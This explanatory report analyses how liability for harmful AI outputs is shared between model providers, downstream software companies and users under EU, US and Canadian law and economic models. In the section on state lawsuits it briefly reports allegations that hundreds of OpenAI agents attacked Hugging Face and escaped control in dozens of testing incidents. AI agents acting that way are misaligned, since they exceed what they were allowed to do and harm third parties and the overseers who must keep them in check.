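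The patient has three years to sue from when they learned, or should reasonably have learned, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. National law can't cap the amount a manufacturer owes.

### Losses that the Directive leaves to national law

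The European Union excluded purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination as grounds for a claim. Most non-medical products in this field can cause little other harm. Jake Moffatt could not claim for his overpriced plane tickets, nor could someone who lost savings on a finance assistant's advice, or an applicant who missed out on a job because the recruitment assistant ranked women lower. Someone could have a claim if a chatbot like Tessa made them ill, because the Directive covers both physical and medically recognised psychological harm.

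People whose losses the new rules don't cover can still sue under national contract, negligence or equality law. For example, the patient can sue the hospital for failing to supervise its doctors. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Claimants would usually still have had to prove the fault itself, and the directive would not have created strict liability. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

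The withdrawal matters least for physical injuries, because the product liability rules give claimants similar help with evidence. Claims for financial loss and discrimination depend on national law, so the same faulty recruitment assistant may be much easier to challenge in one member state than in another. Both systems can also apply in a single lawsuit. If a patient sues a software company and a hospital over the same prescription, the Directive's presumptions would apply to the claim against the company but not to the negligence claim against the hospital.

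## How do North American courts and legislatures divide liability?

In the United States and Canada, the company that sells the finished product is most likely to pay for a harmful answer. A model provider takes on more risk if the model itself is defective or if the provider helped build the product. These conclusions come from older rules and a few early rulings, because none of the AI lawsuits below has produced a final judgment on how a model provider and a downstream company should share a loss.

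An American lawsuit begins with a complaint, which contains one side's allegations. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The rulings in *Garcia* and *Mobley*, the two best-known cases here, were made at this stage. They show what people can sue a technology supplier for, but not what Google or Workday did.

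### Negligence, defects and components

To win a negligence claim, the patient who took methotrexate every day would have to show that a company owed a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused the injury. Most states also recognise strict liability for defective products. The patient would probably bring both claims against the software company.

Claims against the model provider would depend on the component parts doctrine. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida described two ways in which a part's supplier can be liable for harm done by the finished product:

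- The part was defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The second route, substantial participation, can make a supplier liable for a part that wasn't defective, but ordinary cooperation isn't enough. The court cited a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The judge in that case found no substantial participation, noting that most components are designed to work inside another product.

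| What the model provider did | Liable as a component supplier? |
|---|---|
| Sold standard access, and the customer's retriever fetched the wrong schedule | Probably not, since the model only repeated what it received |
| Sold standard access to a model that often misreads dose tables | Possibly, if the court accepts that the model is a product and the misreading is a defect |
| Fine-tuned the model on the customer's notes through an automated service | Unclear, because the provider ran the training but the customer chose the examples |
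| Sent engineers who chose the retriever's settings and wrote the instructions | Quite possibly, even if the model has no defect |

The last row gives providers a reason to keep their engineers away from customers' products, although those engineers may be the most likely to notice a bad setup. Sending customers a list of known failures seems much safer for the provider, because it helps customers without the provider designing anything for them.

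### Google's alleged role in Character.AI

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to fictional characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind it. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app for months, died by suicide.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue, including the claim that Google had made a component of the app. She held that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had only used technology similar to LaMDA, an earlier model that Google had made public. She compared this to a generic drug maker copying the original manufacturer's label. But Garcia also alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's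 design, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's cloud computing.

By this reasoning, a company that publishes a paper about its model isn't supplying a component to everyone who reads it. The ruling doesn't cover publishing the model's weights, which is a harder case because the downstream company builds the developer's own file into its product.

The ruling is least convincing where it relies on cloud computing. If renting out chips counted as helping to design a product, Amazon could be liable for a dosing assistant whose developers it had no contact with. Conway was probably swayed by the combination of allegations. She also observed that Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs, unlike a platform that treats every user the same.

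That observation concerned a separate claim, that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance with it, and routine business services don't count as assistance. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of LaMDA, and Conway found that enough to infer knowledge at this stage. A model provider could face the same argument if its own tests had shown that the model misreads dose tables and it then helped a customer build a dosing product. A provider that never ran the test would be harder to sue on this theory, which gives providers a reason not to test.

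Google denied the allegations, and its spokesperson said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025). No court decided who was right, because Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 that Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Lawyers can still cite Conway's ruling, but it doesn't bind other courts.

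### When the product's maker is bankrupt

*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI entered bankruptcy and put itself up for sale in October 2026. Investors had valued it at more than a billion dollars in 2023. Anyone with a new claim over the app's past conduct therefore has a strong reason to look for a solvent defendant.

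How much a solvent defendant pays depends on the state. Suppose a patient's medical bills and lost wages come to $400,000, and a jury adds $200,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 70% of the fault to the software company, which is bankrupt and pays nothing, and 30% to the model provider.

| Rule | Model provider pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, where each defendant generally pays only its own share | $180,000 | $420,000 |
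| California, negligence, where defendants share liability only for economic losses | $460,000 | $140,000 |
| California, strict liability, if both companies belong to one defective product's supply chain | $600,000 | $0 |

In Florida a jury can also assign part of the fault to the doctor, which reduces what the companies owe. The EU's new rules don't allow that reduction. A Florida patient therefore bears much more of the risk that a small downstream company will fail.

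### A mushroom guide and an aeronautical chart

Strict liability covers products, and a wrong dose is arguably information rather than a product. Conway treated Character.AI as a product only so far as the claims arose from the app's design. She counted failing to check users' ages and programming characters to imitate human mannerisms as design, but not the ideas and expressions in the conversations. She also declined to rule, at that early stage, that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

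This distinction is awkward for the dosing assistant, whose most dangerous feature is a sentence. The closest American precedents are about paper.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product liability covers the physical book and not the ideas in it. (The EU's top court later took a similar view of a newspaper's health tip.) The negligence claim also failed, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

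The plaintiffs had pointed to cases against Jeppesen, which makes charts for pilots. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), the same appeals court had accepted that a landing chart was defective even though its numbers were correct. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side at very different scales, which could mislead a pilot who glanced at it. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the chart accurately reproduced a landing procedure that the US government had got wrong. The court still held Jeppesen strictly liable, reasoning that the company had turned the government's text into its own product.

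The *Winter* court kept these rulings but limited them to technical tools. It compared a chart to a compass, and a mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass. It added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

The dosing assistant looks more like the chart, because a doctor consults it quickly for one number and then acts on it. *Aetna* suggests that the assistant could be defective if it displayed both methotrexate schedules correctly but in a way that made them easy to confuse. *Brocklesby* goes further and could make the software company strictly liable for a misprint already in the formulary.

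Courts may not go that far. Jeppesen sold identical charts to many pilots and could have noticed the government's error and asked for a correction. The software company receives a different formulary from each hospital and may have no way to recognise a plausible misprint. The appeals court also applied state law, so state courts don't have to follow its decision. A legal research assistant that explains a statute at length is closer to the mushroom guide, so its maker has a better argument that it published ideas.

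As in Europe, a careful lawyer would probably avoid the question of whether a dose is a product by suing over the assistant's design. Such a claim fits Conway's definition of a product defect.

### A vendor as its customers' agent

Product liability law does little for someone who loses a job opportunity, so applicants have turned to discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether they could sue the vendor of screening software as well as the employers that used it.

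Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday argued that laws regulating employers didn't cover it because it was a software vendor. But those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

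Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college and hides this from the employers. Workday's lawyer conceded that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about the screening. It seemed to Lin that without agency liability, nobody would be liable.

She also gave an example that the rule doesn't cover. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly used machine learning to recommend some candidates and reject others, which went beyond mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

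The company that sells the recruitment assistant would have trouble distinguishing itself from Workday. Its model provider's position is less clear. The model ranks the applicants, so it isn't much like a spreadsheet. However, no employer asked the provider to take over hiring, and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic require human review of such decisions. The provider therefore has a good argument that nobody delegated anything to it, although *Mobley* doesn't decide the point.

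Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency. The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that the tools disadvantaged protected groups, whether or not anyone intended it. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the later additions to the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside California because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions.

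The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and that on 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group. Workday argues that two different companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to enable them and how to configure them. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison shows little by itself, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. It would be useful to compare how often each set of employers rejected older applicants, but the data exchanged so far contain no ages. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

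Workday's argument about configuration could help any vendor whose customers add their own knowledge. If each employer loads a different hiring guide, applicants will find it harder to show that one common practice harmed them all, but easier to sue the employer that wrote the guide.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026, and its claims are still only allegations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint centres on a July incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It says that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but publicly disclosed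 only 27. Bonta alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and seeks court orders, repayment, surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The case has little bearing on downstream products. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of whether an AI provider's safeguards were adequate, but the safeguards in question are those around OpenAI's own experiments. The complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models but leaves them out or removes them during experiments and training. The court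 has not yet found that OpenAI misled the public about safety. If it does, a customer that chose OpenAI's model because of its safety statements might cite the finding.

Boone reports that at least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, with allegations that include dangerous medical advice. Florida's complaint accuses OpenAI of building a product it knew was unsafe and marketing it as reliable, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. These cases are more relevant to downstream companies because they could lead courts to decide when a chatbot's answers make it defective. But OpenAI both trains the model and sells ChatGPT, so courts won't need to divide liability between two companies.

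### What state statutes say about modified models

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada unsuccessfully suggested that it wasn't responsible for its own chatbot, and that argument would presumably fail in California too.

The statute treats a company that fine-tunes a model the same as the company that trained it, and sets no rule for splitting the loss between them. Defendants keep their other defences, including that someone else was at fault. The software company can therefore argue that the base model misread the table, and the model provider can blame the fine-tuning, but neither can blame the software as if it were a third party.

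Colorado's 2024 AI Act tried to divide responsibility in advance between developers and deployers, the EU's term for businesses that use an AI system. It covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. Developers had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination and give deployers documentation. Deployers had to assess the system's impact, tell people about it and offer an appeal. A company that deliberately and substantially modified a system counted as a developer if the change created a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination. Under that test, fine-tuning a recruitment assistant on an employer's past hiring decisions could easily have made a company a developer, however little computing power it used.

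Those duties never took effect. Colorado postponed them to 30 June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the Act with a narrower law on automated decisions, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It mainly requires documentation from developers, and notices, explanations and human review from the businesses that make the decisions. A company that modifies someone else's screening tool should check the new definition of a developer before January. Preparing the documentation would be sensible in any case, because nobody else can describe what the company's training changed.

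### Can federal law override the states?

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order signed in December 2025, President Trump criticised Colorado's Act by name and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the states' laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

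In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Depending on its wording, such a rule could protect a model provider from state penalties when a downstream company breaks the law, while leaving the downstream company subject to them. The rule wouldn't affect Mobley's federal claims, and *Garcia* relied on general Florida law rather than any statute about AI.

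Federal law already blocks some claims over medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that once a device has passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, patients generally can't bring state-law claims that would impose different safety requirements on it. Most devices go through an easier process called clearance, which usually doesn't block those claims. A company that keeps its dosing assistant outside device law gives up any chance of this protection.

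### Canada

Canada's common-law provinces have no general strict product liability, so a patient there would normally have to prove that the software company or the model provider was negligent. Quebec's Civil Code allows the patient to recover damages for a safety defect without proving fault. Canada has no federal statute like Colorado's. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have given separate duties to those who develop AI systems and those who manage their operation, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

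## How should responsibility be divided?

Courts and regulators have mostly applied rules written for other things to AI products. A legislature starting afresh would need a principle for dividing responsibility between the companies involved. The most useful one is probably that whichever company can prevent a harm most cheaply should have to prevent it. But this principle works badly when prevention takes effort from two companies and neither can check whether the other has done its part.

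### Control and foreseeability

According to the argument from control, each party should answer for what it controls, because people should answer only for harm they could have prevented, and only the party that controls part of a product can change that part. For the dosing assistant, the model provider would answer for the weights, the software company for the retriever and the instructions, and the hospital for its formulary and staff.

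This works well if only one party could have stopped the error. But suppose the retriever fetches the cancer dosing schedule for methotrexate, the model repeats it, and a doctor prescribes it for a patient with arthritis. The doctor had the last chance to stop the error, but may have seen no sign of it on the screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises current rules for exposing the person who approves the last step but not the designer of the retrieval layer that caused the error.

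A party can also give up control. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that the Act relaxes some duties for open models because their developers can't supervise what happens after a download. But the developer chose to publish the model and could have tested it first. If responsibility follows control, it should also cover the choices a party made while it had control.

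Foreseeability rests on the premise that nobody can guard against a danger they had no reason to expect. The software company should expect trouble from a formulary with two methotrexate schedules, and the hospital should expect tired doctors to copy a number without checking it. As Blycha and colleagues point out, the legal test is whether a party could foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it happened. A model provider that sells to medical software companies can therefore foresee wrong doses, even if it never thought about methotrexate. Everyone else in the chain can foresee them too, so foreseeability rules out few parties.

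### Benefit and ability to pay

Another view is that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs, because otherwise they keep the gains and leave the losses to others. Suppose 20 hospitals each pay the software company $20,000 a year, and the company passes $50,000 of the total, or an eighth, to the model provider. If an injured patient wins $2 million and the two companies split the payment in proportion to their shares of the revenue, the provider pays $250,000. It would pay the same whether the model misread the formulary or the company's retriever fetched the wrong page, so neither company would gain much by fixing its own part.

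If responsibility depends on ability to pay, the model provider should compensate the patient whenever the software company can't. This protects the patient, but it lets a small company take risks with the provider's money. Compulsory insurance would be better, since the insurer would pay the patient and could charge careless companies higher premiums. But this requires insurers to cover AI products, and some have begun to exclude them.

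Teichmann's principle of capability is about who can do the work rather than who can pay for it. A model provider has the researchers and computers to retrain a model, while a hospital can check answers against its own patients' records. Teichmann also uses capability to argue for lighter duties on small companies. Lighter paperwork is reasonable, but a wrong dose is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company.

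### The lowest cost of preventing harm

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* follows Steven Shavell's 1987 economic analysis of accident law in arguing that liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) at the lowest cost. The argument assumes that society should minimise the total cost of accidents and precautions, and that companies take precautions when accidents would cost them more than the precautions.

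Suppose a model provider has 100 customers that build medical products, and consider two safeguards:

| Safeguard | Cost if the provider does it | Cost if the customers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model read dose tables reliably | $200,000 once | $10,000 each, or $1 million in total |
| Check each corpus for outdated or conflicting documents | $50,000 per customer, or $5 million in total | $5,000 each, or $500,000 in total |

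The provider should fix the table reading, because one repair serves every customer and saves $800,000. If there were fewer than 20 customers, it would be cheaper for each to make its own repair. Customers should check their own documents, because they already know which formulary is current and the provider would have to find out for each one.

Even the lowest-cost safety check may cost more than the expected harm it prevents. A $5,000 corpus check is worth doing if it prevents at least $5,000 of expected harm, for example by removing a 1 in 400 chance of a $2 million injury.

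It matters where the law puts liability, because the companies are unlikely to reach the cheapest arrangement on their own if the law gets it wrong. If only the customers were liable for misread tables, each of the 100 could in theory pay the provider $2,000 to fix the model. But each would prefer to let the other 99 pay, and a small customer has little chance of organising them.

### When both parties have to take care

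The calculation above treats each safeguard as a job for one party. Suppose the model misreads certain table layouts. The provider can find out which ones, and the software company can convert its formularies to a safer layout, but neither step achieves much without the other. Each step costs $100,000.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
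| Only one | $100,000 | $950,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Both | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |

The software company and the provider should both act, but putting all the liability on the company won't make that happen. Acting alone, the company would have to spend $100,000 to prevent $50,000 of harm, so it does nothing, and neither does the provider, because it isn't liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes more generally that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that isn't liable will invest too little in preventing it.

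Suppose the companies split every loss equally instead. If the provider expects the software company to do its part, it can spend $100,000 to save itself $375,000. If it expects the company to do nothing, the same spending would save it only $25,000. The software company faces the same choice, so both may act or neither may. Splitting losses also weakens the incentive for ordinary precautions. A company that bears half of each loss won't spend $80,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm, because it would save itself only $50,000.

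A better rule would make a company pay the whole loss if it alone skipped its step. Skipping would then save it $100,000 but expose it to $950,000 in expected claims. This works only if a court can tell who skipped which step. The software company can't see how thoroughly the provider tested the model, and the provider can't see whether the software company converted its tables. A contract has the same weakness, because the software company could pay for a list of bad layouts without being able to tell that it was incomplete. Test records and logs may therefore do more to prevent harm than the exact percentages in a liability rule.

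### A bargain between a generalist and a specialist

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the relationship between the two companies as a game. A "generalist" builds a model, and a "domain specialist" adapts it. They first agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then decides how much to invest in the model's performance, and the specialist decides how much to add. A better product earns more revenue, and each company's payoff is its share of that revenue minus the cost of its own work. If either company refuses the deal, both get nothing.

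In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final performance, and each company's costs rise with the square of what it contributes. If the generalist's share of revenue is d, the result is:

final performance = d/(2a) + (1 − d)/(2b)

The generalist contributes the first term and the specialist the second, and a and b measure how expensive improvements are for each company. A company has more reason to invest when its share of the revenue is larger, but its partner then has less reason to.

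Even a generalist that could dictate the terms may therefore choose to share revenue. If improvements cost it twice as much as they cost the specialist (a = 2, b = 1), its profit is highest, at 0.167, when it keeps two thirds of the revenue. If it kept everything, the specialist would add nothing, and the generalist's profit would fall to 0.125. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which shares app revenue with outside developers because their apps make the iPhone more valuable.

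With many specialists, the game produces three kinds: contributors, who improve the model before selling it; free-riders, who sell it unchanged; and abstainers, who stay out of the market. A specialist contributes if it can cover its fixed costs and if the first bit of improvement earns more than it costs. An expensive approval process would probably act as a fixed cost, so it could turn a potential contributor into an abstainer.

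This game models performance and does not include harm to people. It still helps the argument from benefit, because it suggests that the revenue split affects how much work each company does.

### How a weak rule can make products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added a regulator and replaced performance with safety. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both. The companies then bargain and invest as before. With the simplest numbers, their profits are:

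provider's profit = d × s − m²

company's profit = (1 − d) × s − (s − m)²

Here m is the safety of the model when the provider releases it, s is the safety of the finished product, and d is again the provider's share of revenue. Revenue equals s, so customers pay more for a safer product. If the two companies split the revenue equally, these equations give the following results:

| Minimum safety level | Model's safety | Product's safety | Provider's profit | Company's profit |
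|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the company | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 for the company | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the provider and 1.00 for the company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. A rule requiring the company to reach at least 0.38 lowers that level, because the provider then knows that the company must reach 0.38 even if the provider invests nothing. If the provider stops investing in safety, it loses 0.060 in revenue but saves 0.063 in costs, so it stops. The company then invests only enough to reach the legal minimum, which leaves the product about a quarter less safe than it was without the rule.

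The provider and the company may also renegotiate their shares. In one worked example, Laufer and colleagues set the company's safety minimum at 0.49 and let the two choose the split that maximises their combined profit. The provider's share rises from 50% to about 88%, its profit roughly doubles to 0.37, and the company makes no profit. The product's safety falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49.

They prove that in this version of the game, if both companies receive part of the revenue, there is always some weak rule of this kind that lowers safety. A weak rule requires less safety than the product would have reached without it. A rule at or above that level can't lower safety. A strict rule for the company alone can even produce a very safe product, as the fourth row of the table shows, but the provider takes all the profit.

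Regulating both the model provider and the company that adds knowledge can leave both better off. Both would gain if each invested more in safety. But the company invests last, and without a rule it would earn more by investing less than it promised. The provider expects this and invests less itself. A legal minimum makes the company's promise credible, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

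For the dosing assistant, a lenient accuracy rule for the software company could give the provider an excuse to stop improving how its model reads dose tables. Whether EU law resembles the weak rule in the game depends on whether it requires more accuracy from the software company than hospitals would demand anyway.

The game leaves out injured patients and lawsuits, and it assumes that customers can recognise safety and will pay for it. It also assumes that the company can make up for any shortfall in the model, but a company that reaches the model through an interface often can't. A provider with thousands of customers probably won't change its model because of a rule for one kind of product. However, Laufer and colleagues simulate one provider with three specialists, and a rule for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields. They don't test a real market, so their work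 is better evidence that such a rule can lower safety than that it will do so in practice.

Competition between downstream companies could change the result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a game in which one provider sells model access to several competing firms. Only the firms pay for accidents, because the provider doesn't fully control how they train and use the model. The provider may still have reason to invest in safety, because it negotiates an access fee with each firm, and a firm that expects fewer accidents can pay more. That incentive would be weak if the firms couldn't tell a safe model from a dangerous one before buying access.

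### Dividing duties by role

Teichmann combines the four principles to assign duties to each role. The model provider tests for general dangers and documents the model's limits. A company that fine-tunes the model documents and tests its changes. Whoever builds the finished product manages its risks, and the organisation using it supervises staff and keeps logs. Teichmann also wants the AI Office to publish standard contract clauses that would require model providers to tell customers about newly discovered risks and help fix them. The software company, for example, could then be warned about misread dose tables before anyone gets hurt.

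The principles can conflict over who is responsible. If a five-person company fine-tunes a model through an interface and the model starts recommending wrong doses, foreseeability and control over the training examples suggest that the company is responsible. Capability suggests that the provider is, because only the provider can inspect and repair the weights. Teichmann writes that the principles "work together" but doesn't rank them.

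Teichmann suggests a partial answer in the same article, which is to ask in unclear cases who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can fix it. The duties can also be split, so that the small company has to detect the fault and withdraw the product while the provider has to help repair it. This works for duties, but a court awarding $2 million still has to decide who pays. Teichmann relies partly on the AI Liability Directive to help victims, but the Commission has withdrawn it.

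### Regulating the model provider first

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with risks from modified models. Governments could regulate the companies that modify them, require model providers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on negligence law and voluntary guidance. They recommend that governments issue guidance now and include modification risks in any rules for model providers. Governments would directly regulate some of the companies that modify models later, if the evidence justified it.

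The main reason for the proposal is that a regulator would struggle to supervise the thousands of companies that modify models, many of them small. High compliance costs might drive some of these companies out of the market and lead others to ignore the rules. There are far fewer model providers, and they have more money and expertise. Under the proposal, a provider would work out which modifications could make its model unacceptably dangerous and add safeguards where feasible.

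If direct duties did become necessary, Williams and colleagues would apply them only to companies that modify an already regulated model. The duties would apply only if the company had knowingly and significantly weakened the model's safeguards, or had another reason to believe the modification could create an unacceptable risk. The company would then have to register with a regulator and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

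The dosing assistant's maker would probably escape these duties. It doesn't want to weaken the model's refusals, and it may not notice if fine-tuning on pharmacists' notes does so by accident, though a regulator might answer that anyone who follows the research has reason to suspect it. Williams and colleagues have severe dangers such as biological weapons in mind as well as accidents, so they can reasonably leave ordinary dosing errors to medical law, but this means their proposal can't replace that law.

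Their plan to wait for evidence is a more serious problem. They describe verified cases of harm from modified models as "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. A lack of reported cases could mean that modified models are safe or that nobody has traced the injuries to them. Governments could start with registration and basic documentation, which Williams and colleagues say would help regulators understand who modifies models and what risks they create. That would cost companies little, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong dose unless someone also had to report it.

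Duties on providers could also lead them to prohibit modifications altogether or monitor customers much more closely, because those are the easiest ways to avoid responsibility for dangerous modifications. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They also accept that many safeguards would be impractical for open models.

### Testing the model and the product separately

Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", in which the model provider tests the original model on standard benchmarks and the company that customises it tests the result in the setting where people will use it. A company that makes a substantial modification would assess the risks before launch, but wouldn't take on every duty of a new model's provider. For a minor change, the company would only analyse and document the possible consequences.

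They would use the same comparison to decide who pays after an injury. Investigators would ask the original model the question that led to the harmful answer. If it doesn't produce that answer at a statistically significant rate, the company that modified it would be liable, and if it does, the model provider would be. Where both the model and the modification contributed, the patient could claim the full amount from either company. The provider could also be liable if it failed to warn customers about limitations it knew of.

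This comparison suits fine-tuning better than retrieval. A model that becomes unsafe when given harmless documents, as in An and colleagues' experiments, appears safe when tested alone, so the company that added the documents would bear all the liability. Yet the provider might be able to fix the weakness once for all its customers, for much less than they would spend working around it separately, in which case applying the comparison strictly would put liability on the party with the higher costs.

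Hacker and Holweg's rule on joint liability could cover this case if courts define the comparison sensibly. Investigators should test the product with the original model and then with others, keeping its documents and instructions the same. If most of the other models handle the documents safely, that is good evidence that the original model contributed to the harm.

Rare errors are another difficulty. Suppose the original model gives the wrong methotrexate schedule once in 1,000 answers, and the fine-tuned version gives it twice in 1,000. Investigators would need about 23,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Having pharmacists grade them all would be unaffordable. But after an injury, investigators can repeat the doctor's one question and use a simple program to check whether each answer says "daily"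 or "weekly".

They can do this only if the original model still exists. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where providers would deposit reference copies of their models. If a provider didn't take part, courts would presume its model was at fault until the provider proved otherwise. This presumption would require new legislation. Providers have good reason to worry that competitors or criminals would try to steal deposited weights. Under the proposal, a provider could instead rebut the presumption with verifiable documentation, or by showing its evidence to a neutral third party bound to secrecy.
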